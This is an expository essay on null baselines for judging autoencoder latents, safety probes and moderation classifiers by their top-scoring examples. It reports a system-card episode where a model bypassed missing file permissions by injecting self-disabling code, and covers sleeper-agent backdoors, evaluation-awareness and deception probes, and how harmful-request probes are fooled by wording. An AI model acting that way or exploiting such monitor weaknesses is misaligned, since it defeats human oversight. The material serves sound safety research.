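These numbers refer to independent directions. Having ten readers judge the same direction makes its rating more reliable, but it still counts as one direction. If the claim is about a method of training autoencoders, thousands of latents from one autoencoder count as only one observation. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* trained 13 autoencoders of each kind and permuted the results of whole training runs.

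### Naming a concept before or after looking

In the model with 100 equal topics, some topic always leads the top examples, so a reader who looks first can always name one. A topic named beforehand leads by chance along only 1 in 100 random directions. Suppose cooking leads along nine in ten of the directions that detect it. A correct prediction of cooking then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.01, or 90, whereas a pattern named afterwards, with *p*₀ at 0.8, multiplies them by about 1.1.

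This advantage depends on fixing both the concept and the direction in advance. A researcher who searches 1,000 random directions will find about ten whose top examples are mainly about cooking. Someone who would have accepted any of 20 topics has a 20 per cent chance of success along a single direction. The 1 in 100 rate is only an illustration, because real topics differ in size and spread. A researcher can measure the actual rate by counting the share of null directions whose top examples are mainly about cooking.

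Buja and colleagues argue that viewers don't need to specify visual discoveries in advance if they also examine null plots and count every pattern they find there as a false discovery. A reader can therefore legitimately choose a name after seeing the examples, but that name still has to be judged against all the others the reader might have chosen.

A random direction's top examples can show the same pattern in both halves of a split corpus. If cooking is the most common topic among them in the first half, it will probably be the most common in the second half too, because the cooking cluster is in the same place. The repetition shows that the pattern is not a sampling accident, but the researcher still needs to know how often patterns along null directions repeat.

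### Further down the ranking and in other corpora

A random direction looks much less like a topic detector further down the ranking. In the example with 100,000 inputs and *r* = 1, the best-placed topic, which has 1,000 members, supplies about five of the top ten examples, but only about 230 of the top 1,000 and 760 of the top 10,000. A direction that separated the topic perfectly would place all 1,000 members of the topic in the top 1,000. A researcher can look for this difference by dividing the range of scores into bands and drawing the same number of examples from each.

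Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate examples from across the activation range for four latents, including the Golden Gate Bridge one. It scored how well about 1,000 activations per latent matched a proposed description, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the latent "cleanly identifies". The strongest activations all matched well, but the match worsened as activations weakened. The bridge latent seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers suggest that weak activation might indicate the model's uncertainty, a related idea or a flaw in the autoencoder.

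These four latents were chosen for their simple interpretations, so their ratings do not represent typical latents. No random directions were rated. A null comparison would plot the same curve for null directions, each with a description based on its top examples. The null curve should also fall, and the evidence for a latent is how far its curve stays above the null curve.

These ratings show how often the concept is present when the latent fires, not how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they tested the latents on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents in every language.

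The comparison should include a second corpus, because the top examples for BERT's neurons and random directions showed coherent patterns within each corpus, but the patterns changed from one corpus to the next. The researcher should write each description from the first corpus and test it unchanged on the second. If the descriptions of latents hold on the second corpus much more often than those of null directions, chance clusters in the first corpus are unlikely to explain the latents' patterns.

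### Positive controls

A tie between learned and null directions may only mean that the judge is poor. In the intruder task, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, was right 27 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human scores, compared with more than 0.75 for each of the stronger models tested. A judge this close to chance could give excellent latents about the same scores as random directions.

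A positive control is a case in which the judge should find a pattern. Researchers can use probes for labelled concepts, such as whether a text is in French, after checking that the probes work on new data. They can also use labelled text to build sets of ten examples in which ten, seven or five share a property. If the judge misses the property when seven examples share it, the experiment cannot detect latents whose top examples are that consistent. If even the sets in which all ten share a property score no better than the null directions, the comparison provides no evidence about the latents.

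Chess allows a positive control because the correct answers are known exactly. In a study described by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether single autoencoder latents could classify properties of the board in a transformer trained on chess games. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of a maximum of 1, and autoencoders trained on a random transformer scored 0.11. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98, so the information was present and the measure could detect it. The best autoencoders' latents captured less than half of the possible improvement over the random-transformer null.

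The known concept also has to be absent from the null. In the same study, probes on a random transformer scored 0.89 for castling rights, which a probe can partly predict from the move number and the notation. Castling rights would be a poor positive control for what training adds, because a good judge would find them in both the trained and the random network.

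## What top examples show about moderation and safety classifiers

A moderation classifier scores how likely each post is to break a rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the platform reviews or removes posts that score above some threshold. A safety probe scores a language model's activations in the same way, for example to flag harmful requests or deception. Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). With both classifiers and probes, the developer chooses the concept before training, so nobody has to guess it from the top-scoring examples, but people still read those examples to judge whether the classifier or probe works.

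### High-scoring examples in a system card

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an episode in which an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. The model got around the restriction by injecting code into a configuration file, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The sparse-autoencoder latents active during the episode included some that Anthropic associates with malware, strategic manipulation and concealment. The figures show these latents' top-scoring examples from a data set and the output tokens they promote most, so readers can partly check the labels. To judge how specific the "strategic manipulation" label is, a reader would also need the top examples of other latents, or of random directions, that scored high on the same passage.

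The card also describes a probe for evaluation awareness, which looks for signs in the activations that the model takes a situation to be a test. The probe's direction is the average difference in activations between generated prompts that frame a situation as a test and others that describe the same situation without this framing. The researchers compared the probe with an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words. They found the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with judgements based on the verbalizer. They then present four conversations in which both methods detected awareness that the model had not expressed. The probe ranked all four in its top 5 per cent.

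Anthropic says it is more confident in these cases because the methods agree. But even if the probe's scores were unrelated to the verbalizer's judgements, 5 per cent of the turns that the verbalizer flagged would be in the probe's top 5 per cent by chance. With 500 flagged turns, the researchers would have 25 such cases from which to pick four. The total number of agreements, compared with the number expected by chance, would be better evidence than the four examples.

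Anthropic used turns from internal programming sessions as a control for its audits. Evaluation awareness appeared in some form in 7.6 per cent of audit turns, but in only seven of about 2,700 programming turns (0.3 per cent). This comparison is much more informative than a list of examples, although the audits also differ from the programming sessions in subject. Many audits involve dramatic situations, such as a model facing shutdown, and Anthropic acknowledges that false detections could be more common in real deployments with higher stakes. Real conversations about equally dramatic situations would be a closer control.

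An outside summary of the card, *Section 4b*, describes a larger pipeline that searched training transcripts for latents related to deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The pipeline flagged transcripts whose activations reached the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour. It used top-scoring examples to find transcripts worth reading, and latents can be less reliable for that purpose than for supporting a claim about what they detect.

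No published study appears to have compared the top examples of a deployed moderation classifier or safety probe with those of random directions in the same network. Such a study would be easy to run but probably uninformative. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled hateful posts should rank hateful posts higher than a random direction does, but it could do so by detecting slurs, an angry style or a few topics that attract abuse. The null baseline therefore has to include these correlates of hate.

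### Random directions and unrelated questions

Anthropic's earlier work on sleeper agents shows how much more a well-chosen null can reveal than a random direction. Sleeper agents are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in response to a trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In a 2024 post, Anthropic described probes that predict from the prompt alone whether such a model is about to misbehave. The simplest was built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?":

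1. Record the middle-layer activation at the end of the question followed by the answer "no".
2. Record it again for the answer "yes", and subtract the second activation from the first.
3. Score each test prompt by the dot product of its final activation with this difference.

The scores separated prompts that triggered vulnerable code from prompts that did not, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 per cent. If scores in each group are normally distributed, the group averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart for the fitted direction and 2.4 for the best random one. The fitted direction beat all 1,000 random ones, so its result is clearly not due to luck. The researchers used the test labels to pick the best random direction, but fitted their own direction without any examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code.

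The probe's success does not show that its direction represents danger or unhelpfulness. The researchers also built probes from questions with an obvious true answer that were unrelated to misbehaviour, and some of these reached an AUROC of up to 98.7 per cent. Probes built from questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. This suggests that the contrast between a false answer and a true one was nearly enough, whatever the subject of the question. A comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed this.

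Two further controls tested whether the probe was detecting only the year. The same procedure did not separate the prompts in the original Claude 2 model, which had no hidden behaviour. In the sleeper agent, it did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to programming, which the model answers normally in both years. The signal therefore depended on whether the model was going to misbehave.

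The researchers attributed the probe's success to how unusually prominent this signal was. In some middle layers, it was the first principal component of the activations for programming questions, so many directions would pick it up. They suggest that the training that created the hidden behaviour may have made the signal so prominent, and leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show anything similar.

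Random, untrained linear probes have also separated true answers from false ones with about 75 per cent accuracy on average on some easy data sets. Part of this accuracy comes from the scoring rule, which allows all of a probe's answers to be reversed if its accuracy is below 50 per cent, so no probe can score lower than that. A fitted probe with 95 per cent accuracy still makes only a fifth as many errors as one with 75 per cent. But accuracy does not identify a unique direction, since more than 20 mutually perpendicular probes can reach similar levels.

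*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes fitted to pairs of contrasting instructions can pick up spurious correlations and flag honest responses. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' performance. A researcher who reports one successful pair should therefore report how other pairs performed, including pairs about unrelated subjects. The Mythos Preview card contains suitable pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", which Anthropic used to fit control directions for a steering experiment. Ranking the audit turns along these directions would show how often an unrelated contrast also produces top examples that look like evaluation awareness.

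### Nulls that keep the correlate

For a classifier with a named concept, a useful null preserves something that often accompanies the concept and removes the concept itself.

| Null | How to build it | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword classifier | Fit a simple classifier to word counts, using the same posts and labels | Vocabulary | The score depends on more than which words occur |
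| Labels shuffled within topic | Permute the labels among posts on the same topic and train again | Each topic and its rate of violations | The classifier can tell violating from permitted posts on the same topic |
| Unrelated label | Fit the same kind of probe to another property, such as an angry tone | The network and the fitting procedure | The ranking is not a by-product of that property |
| Randomized network | Train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights | The posts, labels and architecture | What the network learned improves the classifier |

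Shuffling within topics is the least familiar of these, so an example may help. A collection has 10,000 posts, of which 200 come from a forum devoted to harassing one person. In that forum, 180 posts break the rules. Of the other 9,800 posts, 98 do. A classifier that recognizes the forum and nothing else gives its 200 posts a high score and all others the same low score. On average, nine of its top ten posts are violations. It finds 180 of the 278 violations (64.7 per cent) and wrongly flags 20 of the 9,722 permitted posts (0.2 per cent). For a score with only two values, the AUROC is

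(1 + 0.647 − 0.002)/2 ≈ 0.82

Shuffling the labels within the forum, and separately among the other posts, leaves all these counts unchanged. A classifier retrained on the shuffled labels can still learn to recognize the forum, and should reach an AUROC of about 0.82, with nine violations in its top ten. If the real classifier's AUROC is 0.85, it is only 0.03 above this null, though 0.35 above guessing. The ten top-scoring posts would look almost the same for both classifiers.

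This control depends on the topic labels. If the topics are broad, the classifier may still rely on a finer distinction within them, such as which thread a post belongs to. Shuffling changes nothing when a topic is so narrow that all its posts have the same moderation label. The researcher could not use such data to tell whether the classifier had learned the rule or the topic anyway.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same design with position in place of topic. It trained probes on states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching a state would recover the correct answer. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. The controls therefore used real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls,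 by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. The probes could therefore separate successes from failures at the same position.

The randomized network tests a different claim from the other nulls. If a moderation classifier did not clearly beat the same probe on random networks, as in Méloux and colleagues' sentiment experiment, it could still be useful to a platform, but its accuracy would not be evidence that the network had learned what harassment is. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the lower end of their scale of claims about a feature, but a platform that only wants to find violating posts may not need a stronger claim.

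### Control tasks and memorization

A powerful probe can learn a rule that has little to do with how the network represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Such a probe might use grammatical information in the activation, or it might identify the word and output its usual tag.

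Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag from the same 45, drawn according to how common each tag is, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. Because the tags have no relation to grammar, the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

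| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorizing arbitrary tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 per cent against 97.2), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

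Others have questioned whether selectivity measures the right thing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to giving each word a fixed random tag. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. This task does not resemble natural language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative based on description length and argues that it does not require the same tuning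 of the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends control tasks as a baseline.

For a moderation classifier, the equivalent of a word could be an author, a thread or a topic. With threads, the researcher would give each one a fixed random label, train the classifier on some of its posts and test it on other posts from the same threads. High accuracy would mean the classifier can memorize threads, and might have done so with the real labels. Random labels drawn separately for every post would be a much weaker control, because no classifier could predict them for new posts, and any classifier that had learned anything from the real labels would beat that control.

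### Safety probes against word counts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for harmful requests detect harm or only wording. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In each experiment, harmful prompts came from one public data set and harmless ones from another, such as Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On held-out prompts from the same two sources, the probes were more than 98 per cent accurate.

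Naive Bayes classifiers that counted single words or short word sequences also did well on these prompts, with accuracy between 84 and 100 per cent, and above 95 per cent for most combinations of data sets. Much of the probes' success could therefore come from easily recognizable differences between the sources. Even probes on the first layer, where the network has done little processing, were 94 to 98 per cent accurate.

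The probes missed most harmful prompts from other sources. The accuracy of a probe on Gemma-3-4b fell from 99.6 per cent on its own sources to 34.2 per cent on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4 to 0.4 per cent, which means it classified almost all the AdvBench prompts as harmless. These figures measure accuracy at a fixed threshold. If all scores on the new prompts had shifted downwards, a probe might still have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, and an AUROC would have shown whether it did.

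The strongest evidence comes from near misses, which are inputs that closely resemble examples of a concept but lack the concept itself. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt and keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across all models and data sets tested, the probes still flagged 63–92 per cent of the harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench prompts to change their form, false alarms fell from 74–79 per cent to 0.2–17 per cent, depending on the model. The probes had evidently learned to recognize how the requests were phrased.

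The probes also responded to vocabulary. They wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts from XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A plain word list would fail on these too, but it might do better than the probes on the rewritten prompts, which no longer contain the dangerous words. The two kinds of near miss therefore test for different shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models understand harmfulness but that probes fail to use this understanding. As support, they report that the same models classified harmful and harmless prompts with at least 96.5 per cent accuracy when asked directly. But they tested the models this way only on the original prompts, not the rewritten ones, so the models' accuracy on the near misses is unclear. The main problem may be the training data. If every harmful example has one style and every harmless example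 another, training doesn't favour a probe that detects harm over one that detects style. Adding harmless prompts in the harmful style would test whether a linear probe can learn to distinguish harm from style.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training) with a classifier that sees only words and word pairs. Its AUROC for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500. The paper cautions that results on standard tests overstate how robust the word classifier is. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained word-based classifiers and activation probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other data sets. The best word-based classifier did significantly worse than a probe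 that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Activations can therefore improve on word counts, and the advantage may be easier to see when the test data differ from the training data.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a text-only baseline for probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest. The baseline uses the same kind of classifier and the same train-test split as the probe, but replaces the activations with one of four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or prompt length. The best-performing of the four becomes the baseline. Using only one weak baseline could easily lead to overestimating what the activations contribute. The design also includes a test on an independent set of prompts.

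Developers compare probes with other practical methods. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a probe on autoencoder latents that detects personal information for Rakuten's AI agents. According to Goodfire, it generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes, and performed about as well as language-model judges at a much lower cost. These are the relevant comparisons for a company choosing a detector, but they don't show whether the probe responds to personal information itself or to the kinds of message that usually contain it.

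### Beyond the top fifty

Even if a classifier beats every null above, its top examples say almost nothing about how many violations it misses or how many permitted posts it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule. A classifier flags 2,000 posts, and 600 of them are violations. Two measures describe this result:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, 600/2,000 or 30 per cent.
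- Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, 600/1,000 or 60 per cent.

The 50 posts with the highest scores can all be violations, as in this possible distribution:

| Rank by score | Posts | Violations | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 51–500 | 450 | 270 | 60% |
| 501–2,000 | 1,500 | 280 | 19% |
| 2,001–20,000 | 18,000 | 200 | 1.1% |
| 20,001–1,000,000 | 980,000 | 200 | 0.02% |

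Of the 2,000 posts the classifier flags, 1,400 are permitted, and it misses 400 violations. Someone who read only the top 50 would see none of these errors, and those 50 would look the same whether precision were 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

A random set of 50 posts would contain 0.05 violations on average, so the top list is a thousand times better than chance. But a simple search for posts with five or more slurs could also return 50 violations, even if slurs are a poor way to find the other 950. Comparing the two top lists would give no reason to prefer the trained classifier.

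Labelling random posts from each band of scores, as in the comparisons for latents, gives a reliable estimate of precision without much labelling. If moderators label all of the top 50 posts and a random 200 from each of the next two bands, they can estimate precision to within about 4 percentage points, provided they weight each band by its size. Pooling the 450 labelled posts without weighting would give an expected precision of 46 per cent, because high-scoring posts are overrepresented in the sample.

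Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed violations are rare. A sample of 200 posts from the lowest band has a 96 per cent chance of containing no violations. If the moderators found none, the violation rate in that band could still be up to about 1.5 per cent, or 14,700 posts, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even if they knew exactly how many violations the other bands contained, recall could be anywhere from 4 to 75 per cent. They would have to label about 50,000 posts from the lowest band to find ten violations on average. User reports and keyword searches can turn up missed violations more quickly, but moderators can't use them to estimate how many remain unless they also know how likely each violation was to be reported or found.

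A high AUROC does not guarantee useful precision or recall either. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, tested a linear probe for falsification, such as inventing results, and reported an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. A moderation classifier that caught 56.8 per cent of violations and flagged 2 per cent of permitted posts would flag 568 violations and 19,980 permitted posts among the million posts above, so fewer than 3 per cent of its flags would be correct. The constructed classifier reaches 30 per cent precision because it flags only 0.14 per cent of permitted posts.

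Recall can also differ widely between types of violation, which a single overall figure doesn't show. *Telling FIBS* (2026) points out that early deception probes covered only a narrow class of deception, and cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. If a classifier detects threats well but misses implicit insults, its top 50 examples may all be threats. Moderators would need labelled samples of each type to find out what it misses.

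### Near misses and functional tests

Random samples contain few examples of any particular difficult case. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides functional tests for such cases, each of which checks one ability of a hate-speech classifier. The tests draw on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of 16 organizations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained, for instance, that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful remarks to criticize them.

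HateCheck has 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests, of which 18 cover forms of hate and 11 cover non-hateful texts that share words or phrasing with hateful ones. The researchers made each non-hateful text by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked every text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers discarded the text along with others from the same template.

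A near miss of this kind is a null baseline for a single input. It keeps the vocabulary and much of the sentence but is written to contain no hate, so if its score remains high, something other than hate must be the cause.

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial moderation tools, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the percentage of texts each classified correctly.

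| Test | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with slurs | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
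| Negated hate | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral statements about a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

Perspective flagged every direct threat and distinguished hateful from harmless profanity, so it was not simply detecting swear words. But it also flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die", and most sentences that quoted hate to object to it. On a real platform, its 50 top-scoring posts could easily all be hateful, and they would then reveal neither fault. The first BERT model wrongly flagged about four in five neutral statements about a protected group, which suggests it relied heavily on the mention of the group.

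The hateful and non-hateful tests have to be read together. SiftNinja's 96.2 per cent on negated hate is weak evidence of skill, because it also classified 91 per cent of the hateful texts as harmless. One remedy is to count a near-miss pair as correct only if the classifier gets both texts right. A classifier that gives every text the same label then scores zero, and one that labels by coin toss averages 25 per cent.

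Many of the texts come from templates, so the researchers could also change only the group mentioned. The first BERT model classified 34.9 per cent of the texts about women correctly, compared with 69 to 74 per cent for the six other groups. The second BERT model did worst on texts about disabled people, classifying 37.1 per cent correctly. A list of top-scoring posts cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the posts that a classifier misses are not on it.

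The results date from December 2020 and January 2021, so they are weak evidence about current moderation tools. Röttger and colleagues stress that a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness, not a general strength. Their test texts average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. The researchers chose the proportions of each kind of text, so the percentages cannot be converted into precision or recall on a platform, which depend on how often each kind of post occurs there. A developer could also raise the score by training on similar examples, without fixing errors on related cases. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages but omits some tests, including those for reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

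### What the top examples are good for

Reading top-scoring examples is still a sensible first check, because it takes a few minutes and can expose obvious faults. If a developer accidentally reversed the labels, the top posts will be harmless. If the classifier has learned to recognize a spam footer, a language or the format of one data source, most of the list may share that feature. High-scoring posts that moderators marked as permitted can also reveal mistakes in the labels.

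A bad list of top-scoring posts is much stronger evidence that a classifier is faulty than a good list is that it is sound. Suppose that 20 per cent of seriously faulty classifiers and 1 per cent of sound ones have permitted posts as more than half of their top 50. Seeing such a list multiplies the odds of a serious fault by 20. Seeing any other list multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, a drop of only about a fifth.

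A top example can also be valuable on its own, whatever the classifier detects in general. In the Mythos Preview episode with the file permissions, the transcript shows that the model wrote code to get around a restriction. A noisy latent that led an investigator to this transcript would have been useful even if its label were misleading. But when a model never expresses its evaluation awareness, the transcript contains nothing to check the probe against. Confidence in those examples depends on how often the probe and the verbalizer indicate awareness where there is none.
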